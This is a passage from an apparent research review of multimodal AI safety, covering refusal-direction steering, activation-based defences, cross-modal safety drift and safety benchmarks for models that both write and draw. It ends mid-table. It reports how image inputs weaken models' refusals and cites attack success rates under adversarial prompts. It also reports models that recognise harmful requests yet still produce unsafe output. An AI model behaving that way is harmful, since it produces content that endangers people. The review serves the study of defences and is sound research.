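If the language model already has a refusal direction, strengthening it might make the model refuse harmful images too. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* tests this with a method called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering). The researchers computed the direction in the usual way, from refused and accepted text requests. They first steered with a simple formula:

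new activation = h + α × (h · r) × r

Here h is the activation, r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. The formula amplifies h's component along r, so activations on the refusal side move further toward refusal and the others move away from it.

The team applied the text refusal direction to one layer at a time in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 while the models described safe and unsafe images. In the vast majority of layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried over to images. But the models also refused many safe images. Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of all safe images when steered at layer 10.

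This happened because both safe and unsafe images produced activations with a large component along the refusal direction. The team averaged the activations for 128 randomly coloured images and subtracted that average to remove what all images have in common. Suppose these plain images average 10 along the refusal direction, a holiday photo scores 9 and a violent photo scores 12. The formula above would push both photos toward refusal. After the subtraction, the holiday photo scores −1 and the violent photo scores 2. MARS steers only activations with a positive score, so it would steer only those for the violent photo.

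MARS also chooses the layer automatically, without using harmful images. It sets the size of the push to the distance from the activation to the average accepted text request or the average refused one, whichever is nearer. A photo that scores 0.1 can therefore get as strong a push as one that scores 2, which may explain some of the remaining refusals of safe images. The table gives the percentage of images that each model refused to describe.

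| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, MARS | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS without centring | Safe, MARS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 26.4 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 97.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 66.4 | 5.3 |

Centring was essential in Molmo2 and InternVL, which refused most safe images without it. In the two Qwen models, it was closer to a trade-off because it also lowered refusals of unsafe images by 15 to 19 points.

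MARS left accuracy on general visual questions almost unchanged in four models, but in Qwen3.5, accuracy on the MMMU benchmark fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. In the older LLaVA 1.5, MARS raised refusals on unsafe images by 28 points, although the model had refused only 33 of the 100 malicious text requests used to find the direction. Even weak safety training in text had therefore produced some tendency to refuse that MARS could amplify.

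Refusal rate is an incomplete measure of safety. On HADES, MARS raised InternVL's refusal rate from 17% to 88%, but the share of responses that a safety classifier judged safe rose only from 63% to 80%. Before MARS, many responses were evidently harmless without being refusals, and with MARS, some responses that contained a refusal phrase were apparently still unsafe.

### Five models and four families

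*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several such directions in five models, at three layers each. It first measured how activations change when a harmless image is added to a request that the model refuses as plain text. Harmful images shifted the activations in a similar direction, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99 between the two average shifts, so most of the shift reflects the presence of an image rather than its content.

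Subtracting this general shift restored many refusals. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate on harmful requests with images rose from 16% to 62%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 16%. Subtracting the general shift produced more refusals than subtracting the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

The image shift also overlaps with a direction computed from refused and answered text requests. Their cosine was positive in all 15 combinations of model and layer, averaging 0.35 and ranging from 0.17 to 0.65. The probability of all the results being positive by chance is about 3 in 100 if only the five models are counted as independent. The paper's figure of about 3 in 100,000 also treats the three layers within each model as independent. The size of the cosines is better evidence of overlap than their sign, since random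 directions would give values of around 0.02.

According to the paper, the overlap exists because both directions run from refusal toward compliance. The audit measured how an activation moves when an image is added to a refused text request, whereas MARS measured where an image's activation lies and found it on the refusal side. These results are compatible because an image can move a request away from refusal and still leave it on the refusal side of the average accepted text.

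No defence worked best in every case. For each defence, the table shows the average gain in refusals, then the number of model and layer combinations in which no other defence did better on both refusals and accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Method | Average gain (points) | LLaVA-1.5 (of 6) | Qwen (of 6) | Pixtral (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the general image shift | 21.9 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
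| Subtract the text-derived direction | 17.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the shift specific to harmful images | 25.9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tell the model to ignore the image | 26.7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Subtract a random direction | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The text-derived direction, which was the most similar to the one in MARS, did worse than all the others except the random control. But the intervention was simpler, with no centring and no automatic choice of layer.

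Yin and colleagues also exchanged image-shift directions between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, whose activations have the same number of entries. They found cosines below 0.04 and no gain in refusals. The two models may still work similarly, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to store the same property in the same coordinates. Poppi and colleagues therefore fitted a map between models before moving safety directions, a step that Yin and colleagues did not take.

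The gains are also smaller under a different scoring method. The main results, like the MARS refusal rates, come from matching stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the models refused 11% to 32% of harmful requests with images before the image shift was subtracted, and subtracting it added 41 points on average. When a language model judged the replies instead, the models refused 81% to 95% before the subtraction, which then added 8 points on average. The judge also counts deflections and soft refusals, so part of the apparent loss of safety with images may be a change in how models decline.

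### Sharing across modalities and across harms

MARS tests whether a direction is shared across modalities, meaning that one derived from text also works on images. Because its text requests mix many harms, it can't show whether a direction is also shared across harm categories, such as one derived from hateful text that also works on violent text.

The per-category results for MARS come from VideoSafetyBench, which has 2,264 harmful video requests in 13 categories. Qwen3-VL's overall refusal rate rose 59.4 points, from 28.8% to 88.2%, although the steering direction came from text and the centring from still images. Qwen3.5 gained 52 points, Molmo2 about 40 and InternVL only 7. These figures cover harmful requests only, so they don't show how often the steered models would refuse harmless videos. The next table gives rounded refusal rates before and after steering for six categories.

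| Category | Molmo2 | InternVL 3.5 | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 49 → 92 | 12 → 22 | 47 → 97 | 51 → 93 |
| Hate | 10 → 67 | 0 → 7 | 11 → 89 | 13 → 85 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 39 → 84 | 4 → 16 | 48 → 96 | 45 → 91 |
| Privacy | 34 → 57 | 1 → 7 | 20 → 89 | 20 → 68 |
| Defamation | 17 → 51 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 69 | 6 → 64 |
| Sexual content | 18 → 32 | 5 → 10 | 23 → 65 | 15 → 43 |

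Sexual content had the smallest gain of all 13 categories in every model except InternVL, while hate had one of the largest. The text requests used to derive the direction may cover sexual content poorly, or the models may be less likely to recognize it in these videos. Because the same direction, derived from a mix of harms, was used for every category, the broad gains don't show that a direction derived from one harm would work on another.

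The same caution applies to fine-tuning. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained two models to refuse harmful requests, including requests to locate something in an image. After training, the models refused at least about 86% of these location requests in every harm category, and usually more than 95%. Training on a broad set of harms could produce this result even if the models learned each harm separately.

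### Cross-modal safety drift

Some harmful requests can be identified only by considering the text and image together. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use "cross-modal safety drift" to describe cases where an image gives harmless-looking text a dangerous meaning. In their pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the danger, but 53.3% were safe when the danger became apparent only with the image.

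The 200 failures examined from Qwen3-VL-8B fell into two patterns. In 37% of cases, the model seemed to overlook the danger. When asked how to communicate clearly in a high-pressure situation, for example, it gave general advice and ignored the picture, which showed a woman pointing a gun at a man. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content without treating it as a safety concern. One such reply was a cheerful slogan for a challenge to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours.

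The team also measured attention at the layers where steering most affects refusal. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention to the image. The two percentages are hard to compare, because a dangerous object may occupy only a small part of a picture. If it covers 3% of the visual tokens, it would receive 3% of the attention even if attention were spread evenly across the image.

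The steering experiment is more informative. The team took the model's average activation for harmful text it refused and subtracted its average activation for risky image requests it had answered. Adding this difference to the activations for risky image requests made the model more likely to refuse them. Directions from just before the main refusal layers were the most selective, affecting risky requests much more than ordinary ones.

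Xiao and colleagues then trained the direction to keep its effect on risky requests but affect ordinary ones less. On SIUO, a test in which the text and image are each harmless alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses fell from 47% to 20%. Responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model did not simply refuse more. But on another test, with safe text and unsafe images, the four main models still gave unsafe responses 59% to 91% of the time. That test counts refusals by keyword, so it may miss useful warnings. The method also requires harmful image requests to build the direction, so it is weaker evidence than MARS that safety data in text is enough.

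### Concepts that do not carry over

The overlooked dangers might come from a more general weakness in the link between vision and language. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on paired image and text data from which they had removed certain everyday concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. The vision encoder and the language model had each already learned these concepts, but the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the training data included them.

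If developers filter harmful pictures out of the paired data, a model could likewise recognize a danger in text but not in an image. This is only a possible cause, because Gideoni and colleagues did not test harmful concepts or refusal. They also deliberately used a vision encoder trained without any text. LLaVA normally uses CLIP, which has already learned from pairs of images and captions, and this may reduce the problem.

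Also, a missing concept can explain only some of the failures that Xiao and colleagues examined. In most cases, the model detected the risky content but still answered as if it were harmless, so a better link between pictures and words would not be enough to make it refuse.

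## Models that both write and draw

The vision-language models in the previous section accept images but produce only text. A unified model can produce either text or images, so researchers can compare how one system handles harm in each. The comparison is more informative when text and image generation share more of the model, and unified models differ widely in how much they share.

### What text and image output share

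In the simplest design that *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes, text and images form a single stream of tokens. Janus-Pro, for example, produces a picture as 576 image tokens, one for each square of a 24-by-24 grid, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The same language model produces both text and images, and only the components that handle image input and output are separate.

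A second design joins a language model to a diffusion decoder. BLIP3-o freezes an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trains a diffusion network to generate images from its activations. The same weights process the prompt for both text and image output, but only image output uses the diffusion network. The image generator Qwen-Image is built similarly, with Qwen2.5-VL as its text encoder.

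BAGEL has separate transformer experts for understanding and generation, with shared self-attention. Each expert can therefore use the other's activations, even if they have no weights in common.

Even when a model uses the same weights to write and draw, it may be unable to express in one form what it has learned in the other. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro and another unified model, Harmon, to draw 600 fictional people from their names. They updated only the language model in each, so everything learned had to be stored there. The models drew features such as eye colour and hairstyle accurately, but their written answers about the same features were barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time.

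In a second experiment, Janus-Pro learned made-up words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and could draw new combinations of them, so it had not simply memorized pictures. It put shapes in the right position in about 97% of images, but its written answers about the position words were right less than 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. The training only included drawing tasks, so the models may have stored the information without learning to use it in text. The tests measured answers and images, not activations, so they can't show where in the models the two outputs diverge.

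The team also tested a safeguard, using feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. After being trained in text to refuse, Janus-Pro refused 89% of requests that named feet, but it could still draw them and refused far less often when the request used an unfamiliar expression. Aerni and colleagues attribute this to the gap between text and images. But refusal training also leaves chat models able to write harmful text, so the result may not be specific to models that draw.

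### Violation rates in UniSAFE

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, also called UniSAFE and published in March 2026, has 6,802 cases covering seven tasks. In four tasks, the model produces an image: drawing from text, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and editing over several turns. In the other three, it produces text. The team tested 15 models and used three automated judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) to decide whether each output broke the rules.

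The table gives the percentage of violations when the input was text only. Each cell shows the rate for images, then the rate for text.

| Model | Average | Gemini judge | GPT-5 nano judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 / 6.2 | 27.3 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 12.3 | 23.4 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 / 36.4 | 45.4 / 22.6 | 48.9 / 52.3 | 37.7 / 34.3 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 / 54.5 | 55.4 / 42.9 | 79.8 / 69.7 | 65.2 / 50.8 |
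| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 / 43.1 | 26.5 / 34.6 | 63.5 / 56.6 | 37.8 / 38.0 |

Every judge gave GPT-5 and BAGEL higher rates for images than for text. For Gemini 2.5 and Nexus-GEN, the judges disagreed about which output was worse. The two Gemini rates also come from different models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the three judges, and it was the most lenient of them on its own answers.

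The team checked the judges against people, who rated a sample of outputs for risk. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the average ratings from people and judges had a correlation of 0.962. They therefore ranked the combinations similarly, but may still have disagreed on individual outputs. People gave Gemini's text a higher average risk than its images (1.69 versus 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3). These averages also depend on how often Gemini refused, because a refusal counted as 0 and a harmless output as 1.

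The image and text tasks cover different harms. The image list has seven categories and the text list has nine. Cybersecurity, privacy and financial scams appear only in the text list, and copyright and the use of people's likenesses only in the image list. The targets are also separate, with 781 for images and 1,226 for text. The text requests present the harmful part as an ordinary task such as translation, while the text-to-image prompts describe the finished scene. The gap between GPT-5's two rates could come from any of these differences as well as from the model.

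The low text rate and the higher image rate are also hard to compare because they may reflect different safeguards. GPT-5's refusals to write something usually came from the model itself, whereas all image refusals, for both GPT-5 and Gemini, came from the surrounding system. These results are for models from 2025, and both companies have since released newer ones.

### Recognizing harm and still producing it

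A unified model can inspect its own pictures, so it may be able to recognize a harmful image that it has just produced. Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its outputs were unsafe and compared its answers with the judges' verdicts:

self-awareness score = cases where model and judge agree / all cases

Most of the leading models scored around 60% and had high violation rates. GPT-5 had the lowest average risk but also a low self-awareness score. The paper reports that some models recognized harmful requests but still failed to block the unsafe output.

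The score doesn't measure how often a model recognizes its own harmful outputs, because it also counts harmless outputs that the model labels correctly. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 outputs are harmful. If it labels all 100 harmful, it scores 60% and has recognized all 60 harmful outputs. If it correctly labels 40 of the harmful outputs and 20 of the harmless ones, it also scores 60% but has recognized only 40 of the 60. It would be more useful to report the share of harmful outputs that the model labels harmful, along with how often it labels harmless ones harmful.

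The score also measures only whether the model recognizes harm in a finished picture, which it takes in as an image and judges in text. It may detect a weapon this way even if its activations didn't represent the picture as harmful while it was drawing. For text, Zhao and colleagues showed that a chat model can represent a request as harmful and still accept it. An equivalent test for images would have to measure the activations during drawing.

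Even if that information is present, the model may have no opportunity to act on it. In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, the software starts the reply with a marker that makes the model draw, so the model can't begin with a written refusal. Withholding the image would require another method, such as a separate check before or after drawing.

### Better models draw more harmful images

A model can also get a low violation rate by failing to follow instructions. Show-o broke the rules in 15.5% of text-only tasks, and its successor, Show-o2, broke them in 54.1%. Lee and colleagues suspect that Show-o2's new language model is partly responsible. When the instruction appeared as text in a picture, Show-o never broke the rules, and its average risk score was exactly 1, the score for a harmless answer without a refusal. It may have been unable to read the instructions.

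The same problem affects comparisons with ordinary image generators. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five unified models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They turned off all external safeguards, generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts, and labeled them with OpenAI's moderation tool. The unified models generally produced more unsafe images. On a set of long, detailed prompts, their average unsafe rates ranged from 30% to 61%, compared with 28% and 20% for the two diffusion models.

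The diffusion models often produced garbled pictures or drew the words of the prompt. To see whether this explained the gap, the team took 50 prompts from the forum 4chan and replaced the unsafe words to make a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images 80% of the time with the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the time with the harmless versions. For the faster Turbo version, the rates were 66% and 66.5%. No unified model exceeded 5.5% with either set, and Janus-Pro and VILA-U produced no damaged images.

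The moderation tool rated 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. If 80% of a model's images are damaged, its unsafe rate can hardly exceed 20%, even if every intact image is unsafe. Damage was about as common with harmless prompts, so the unsafe words did not cause it. Leng and colleagues conclude that the unified models looked less safe because they understood the prompts better, not because their alignment was worse. But the damage test used only 4chan prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap on other prompts damage explains.

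A translation test supports their explanation. When the team translated the long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models produced damaged or unrelated pictures, so their unsafe rate was zero. Two of the unified models, Janus and VILA-U, still had average unsafe rates of 18% and 24%.

### Unified models and their language models

Developers usually build a unified model from an existing language model, which may already have had safety training. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that safety remains. Its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. An automated judge checks each output twice, once with a summary of the user's intent and once without, and counts it as safe only if it passes both times. The judge agreed with people on about 94% of cases in each check.

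The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 630 harmful text requests, before and after developers turned the language model into a unified one.

| Unified model | Original language model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5 | 87.6 |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 96.5 | 79.7 |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | 89.4 |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | 66.0 |
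| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.1 | 51.4 |

Every model became less safe, but the three built from the same 7-billion-parameter model differed greatly. Show-o2 even refused more often than its original language model (52% compared with 27%).

The team also measured the probability that each model's first token would be a refusal word. It was 94.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17.3% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL. These prompts contained no images, so difficulty understanding pictures can't explain the drop. However, the probabilities don't match how the models answered. The judge classified only 27% of Qwen's answers as refusals, and BAGEL gave safe answers about half the time. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but some of the refusal words may also begin ordinary answers, and BAGEL may decline using different words.

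It is also unclear whether learning to draw caused the loss of safety. Orgad and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction data made a chat model less safe even though it never learned to draw, so further training of any kind could have the same effect. Peng and colleagues describe the result as an observation about current training methods, which generally add no safety training after unification. A cleaner test would give the same language model the same amount of extra training without image generation.

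The DeepSeek models come closer to such a control. Janus-Pro, which started from a base model without safety training, gave safe answers to 63.5% of the text requests, compared with 97.8% for DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a vision-language model. DeepSeek-VL-Base, which started from the same base model as Janus-Pro but does not draw, scored 64.8%. The missing safety training therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Chat.

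BLIP3-o avoids the problem for text by keeping its vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, frozen. In UniSAFE, its output broke the rules in 47.7% of text-only tasks, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL alone. The rate was 61.6% when it generated images from text, so preserving the language model's behaviour did not make the images safe.

The two benchmarks also give different estimates of how much less safe BAGEL is than a specialized model. On Uni-SafeBench's text requests, Qwen2.5-VL was safe 98.7% of the time and BAGEL 51.4%. In UniSAFE, their violation rates were only about 6 points apart. Uni-SafeBench's text requests are openly harmful, so safety training clearly affects how models respond to them. UniSAFE disguises its text requests, and Qwen2.5-VL fails on nearly half of them, which leaves less room for BAGEL to do worse.

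### BAGEL's results by category

BAGEL's category scores are the closest published evidence on whether one model has the same weak points in writing and drawing. Peng and colleagues tested its text output with harmful questions paired with harmless pictures, and its image output with 30 prompts in each subcategory. The table shows the percentage of safe outputs.

| Category | Text answers | Images |
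|---|---|---|
| Biased opinions | 100.0 | not tested |
| Physical and mental harm | 62.3 | 30.0 |
| Privacy | 51.9 | 82.2 |
| Sensitive topics | 47.5 | 73.3 |
| Toxic content | 29.7 | 60.0 |
| Unethical activities | 19.4 | 66.7 |
| Overall | 38.6 | 63.6 |

Physical and mental harm had the lowest score for images, but the highest for text among the categories tested on both outputs. The difference is larger in some subcategories. BAGEL was safe on 57% of self-harm questions but 20% of self-harm drawings. For illegal activities, it was safe on 7% of questions and 63% of drawings. Across the 13 subcategories that both tasks cover, the rank correlation between text and image scores is only about 0.2.

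This is weak evidence of separate internal mechanisms. A single image changes a subcategory's score by more than 3 points, and the text and image requests differed. Some images may be safe only because BAGEL can't draw what the prompt asks for. Peng and colleagues suggest this explanation for privacy, where a harmful image might have to show a recognizable person. The judge's instructions for images also had no refusal label, so the reported refusal rate of zero for image generation doesn't show whether BAGEL ever declined.

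BAGEL's images were safer overall than its text here, but UniSAFE found the opposite. At least for this model, which output is safer therefore depends on the benchmark.

Lee and colleagues report UniSAFE results by category for only three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2. These models were weak on illegal and dangerous content in both text and images, and had fewer violations for sexual and disturbing content. Relative to the average, violation rates varied more between categories for text-only tasks (0.33) than for drawing from text (0.18). These differences are still compatible with a shared refusal mechanism that responds to separate harm detectors.

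None of these experiments measures how a unified model represents harm internally. To test this directly, researchers could find a direction for each harm category in one model, steer along it, and check whether both the text and the images change. No published study appears to have done this. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* addresses a related question about text and image inputs, but all ten of its models answer only in text. The test would be simplest in a model like Janus-Pro, where both outputs pass through the same layers. In BAGEL, researchers would have to look for directions in each expert separately, because a direction from one may have no meaning in the other.

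## Why the text and image results differ

The table compares the main experiments on transfer between harm categories. It includes one new case, *AlignGuard* (2024), which trained an image generator to avoid one harm category at a time and then tested it on the others.

| Experiment | What it measured | Place of intervention | Alignment training | Transfer between categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
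| Joad and colleagues | Refusal | Chat model activations | Yes | Yes, but mostly between reasons for refusing |
| Orgad and colleagues | Harmful answers | Chat model weights | Yes | Yes, in almost all pairs |
| Park and colleagues | Word meaning | Text encoder vectors | No | Little |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Picture content | U-Net weights | No | Rates fell in every category, for unclear reasons |
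| Xiang and colleagues | Picture content | Noise predictions | No | Strong on violence prompts, weak on sexual ones |
| Poppi and colleagues | Picture content | Text encoder output | In some of the encoders | Not tested by category |
| *AlignGuard* | Picture content | Added weights | One category at a time | Yes, to every category |

Transfer is clearest in chat models, but it also occurred in some image experiments, so the contrast between text and images is weaker than it first seemed. An explanation has to account for the differences among image experiments as well as the gap between images and text.

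### Training on one harm and testing the others

*AlignGuard* trains a separate "expert" for each category in the CoProV2 dataset. Each expert is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Every expert reduced inappropriate images in all the categories, often outperforming the one trained for the category being tested. With the self-harm expert, for example, the rate of inappropriate images was 0.25 on self-harm prompts, 0.26 on violence prompts and 0.22 on sexual prompts.

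This is the closest image counterpart to the cross-category pruning of chat models. The paper suggests that the categories overlap, since scenes of violence and self-harm often contain blood, and hate prompts may include sexual slurs. Orgad and colleagues removed overlapping requests before choosing which weights to prune, so overlap is less likely to explain their results.

Another possibility is that training an expert to avoid almost anything makes images blander. Researchers could measure how much of the effect is unrelated to harm by training an expert to avoid a harmless subject, such as boats.

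However, the paper concludes that the experts encode distinct concepts. One LoRA trained on all the categories together did no better than the single-category experts, but merging the separate experts worked considerably better. If they had all learned the same thing, merging them should have added little, unless it also made the correction stronger. The image results therefore look more like partial sharing than complete separation.

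### One response to many harms

Alignment training teaches a chat model to respond similarly to requests involving many different harms. If this also links the model's internal representations of those harms, transfer between harms should be strong in aligned chat models and weak in most image generators, which have no such training.

The best support for this explanation comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that harmful answering was easier to separate from other abilities in aligned models. They also found that refusal correlated strongly with this separability across models. But separability is not the same as transfer between categories, so a more direct test would repeat the cross-category pruning on the pretrained version of each model. The explanation predicts that pruning one category would affect the others much less in those versions.

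*AlignGuard* is evidence against a strict version of the explanation. Each expert learned to avoid only one category of harm, so its training could not have tied several harms to one response, but its effect still spread to other categories.

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an image system something closer to a refusal without changing the image generator. An "auditor" network checks the partly finished picture late in the denoising process and marks any unsafe region. A second model, an inpainter, then generates five repainted versions of that region. The system uses the best one if it makes the picture safer without losing too much quality or departing too far from the prompt.

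In the first stage of its training, which the team calls "refusal supervised fine-tuning", the inpainter receives unsafe prompts and pictures with the unsafe part masked, and learns to fill the gap with something safe. The second stage uses one safe-or-unsafe label for both nudity and violence. The inpainter thus learns a single type of response to both harms, as a chat model learns a single type of response to many.

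The system reduced the success rate of attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 8.25% to 1.94% with one set of adversarial prompts and from 7.00% to 1.79% with another. The effect was smaller in FLUX.1-dev, where one rate fell from 8.25% to 6.99%. The team took the starting rates from a published benchmark, so differences in setup may account for part of the change.

These results don't show whether the refusal spread to other categories. The team trained the system on nudity and violence together and reports its main results by attack and generator, not by type of harm. It also says that discriminatory imagery, for example, would not trigger the auditor however severe it was. In those cases the inpainter would never run, even if it had learned to paint safe replacements for many kinds of harm.

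GuardPaint nearly implements the model described earlier, in which many detectors trigger one response. The auditor makes a separate risk map for each harm, and the same inpainter handles every region it marks. Researchers could test whether the response generalizes by bypassing the auditor and masking self-harm or hate imagery by hand. They could also train the inpainter on nudity alone and test it on violence. If one learned response is enough to connect harms, the trained inpainter should produce safe replacements in the new category more often than the original does.

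### Willingness and content

The results may also differ because text studies often measure whether a model will answer, while image studies measure what a picture contains. A single decision to refuse can affect every harm category, but a picture of a nude person has little in common with a picture of a robbery. When Ma and colleagues compared the meanings of finished harmful texts instead of refusals, most categories formed recognizable clusters.

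The pruning results show that this can't be the whole explanation. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and began the answer for the model, pruning for one harm still reduced harmful answers about others. But their StrongREJECT scores measure something between the model's willingness to answer and the content of its answer, not how much hate or violence the answer contains.

The image experiments also suggest that the choice of score affects how much transfer is found. Xiang and colleagues found strong transfer on violence prompts, scored with the broad Q16 detector, and weak transfer on sexual prompts, scored with NudeNet. *AlignGuard* measured the general rate of inappropriate images and found transfer to every category.

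If scoring explains the contrast, text and images should show the same pattern when both are given a general score and a category-specific one. Pruning a chat model for malware would then make its hateful answers much less useful but have less effect on how much hateful language they contain. Erasing nudity from an image model would lower a general score on violence prompts more than it reduced visible injuries. If pruning for malware instead reduced hateful language as much as usefulness, the difference in scoring would explain little.

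### Visible patterns and written answers

Image harms may also be more varied than written harms because they depend on particular things in the picture. In these experiments, at least, written harms share a common form in which a user asks for something and the model provides a helpful answer. For example, instructions for making malware and for hurting someone can both be numbered lists.

Studies that use sparse autoencoders to find individual features in image generators offer some support. In *D-Scope* (2026), one feature out of 18,432 separated nude from non-nude images with an AUROC of 0.980, though the test set had only 35 nude images and 83 others. In *PEAK* (2026), features selected for violence responded mainly to blood and injured body parts. When the researchers suppressed these features, the violent content changed, so the features seem to help produce it.

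Blood could also explain transfer between image categories. Suppressing the features that represent blood might reduce violence, self-harm and shocking images but have no effect on a racist symbol. A test that covered only the first three categories would then appear to show a shared harm mechanism. Suppressing the same features in harmless pictures of surgery or butchery would be a useful check. If the blood disappeared there too, the features would represent a visual pattern rather than harm itself.

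Researchers have also pruned image generators. *ConceptPrune* (2024) removes the neurons that matter for a chosen concept, such as an object, an art style, gender or nudity. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to audit models after erasure, and tests nudity separately from fictional characters such as Spider-Man. No published study appears to have repeated the chat-model experiment by pruning the neurons for one visual harm and measuring the effect on others.

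Such a study would have to compare any overlap between harms with the overlap between related harmless concepts. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), the prompts "Cat" and "Cat on a Table" shared 7 concept neurons, while 17 were unique to the first prompt and 20 to the second. So most of the neurons may differ even when one prompt includes the whole subject of the other. A similarly small overlap between hate and violence would not show that an image generator handles them separately.

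Some image harms, such as drug use suggested by a syringe next to white powder, don't fit this explanation. The link *AlignGuard* proposes between hate and sexual content is in the wording of the prompt, not in a shared visual pattern. Text harms aren't all instructions either, since a model can write a hateful poem.

If the common form of the answers explains the transfer, pruning weights chosen using harmful instructions should weaken a chat model's ability to write other harmful instructions more than its ability to write harmful text in a different form, such as a hateful comment in a forum discussion. If both fell equally, the common form could not explain the transfer.

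### Paired prompts and keyword lists

The methods may favour different results. Many text studies subtract harmless activations from harmful ones and average the differences. Poppi and colleagues do the same with paired prompts for image generators. Averaging preserves what the harm categories have in common and weakens what is specific to each.

Suppose six category directions each combine a shared part of length 1 with a part of length 2 that is unique to that category and perpendicular to everything else. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.2. When the six directions are averaged, the shared part keeps its length of 1, but each unique part shrinks to 1/3. The average has a cosine of 0.58 with every category, so it can affect all six even though they have little in common.

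A keyword list, by contrast, contains specific words such as "ambush" and "bigotry" but doesn't pair them with harmless words to cancel their ordinary meanings. The resulting vectors represent many subjects as well as any property the harms share.

Poppi and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same text encoders, though their experiment had a different aim. The table gives the percentage of harmful images the generators produced from the mostly sexual prompts in MMA-Diffusion. The third column shows results with the vector for a string of six category names, and the last shows results with the average difference between paired prompts.

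| Generator | Unsteered | Category names | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 27.9 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 21.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 30.3 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 39.9 | 39.9 | 5.2 |

Paired prompts worked better than category names in every generator, and the difference was greatest in Z-Image-Turbo, where the category names had no effect. This supports the idea that the method partly determines how much common structure researchers find. But the comparison was between many full prompts and only six category names, and the two resulting vectors may differ in length. A longer list of keywords might have done better. Even the six names were enough to remove most of the harmful images in the FLUX models, so keywords can sometimes capture a shared component.

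Differences between harm categories can still appear when prompts are paired. Park, Jeong and colleagues used matched pairs in chat models and found harm signals specific to some categories. In Poppi and colleagues' experiment, choosing directions to match a prompt's category worked better than using one average direction.

That experiment could also have tested transfer directly. The paired dataset has no self-harm category, so the team used the violence direction for self-harm prompts. The paper reports only the combined rate, but separate results for self-harm prompts with each direction would show whether violence is a better match for self-harm than, say, sexual content is.

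If the text and image results differ because the studies used different methods, swapping the methods should largely reverse the difference. Keyword vectors for separate harms should look more varied in a chat model, and matched pairs should reveal a stronger common component in an image generator. The pruning results would still be harder to explain this way, because the team tested whether the model could still write harmful answers and did not compare directions.

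### A rank of 1 and a rank of 187

The two most striking numbers in this debate also come from different methods. Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 for harm in a language model, while Park and colleagues found 187.47 for unsafe terms in an image generator's text encoder. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that text harms lie along one line while image harms fill a space of 187 dimensions.

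| | Shah and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
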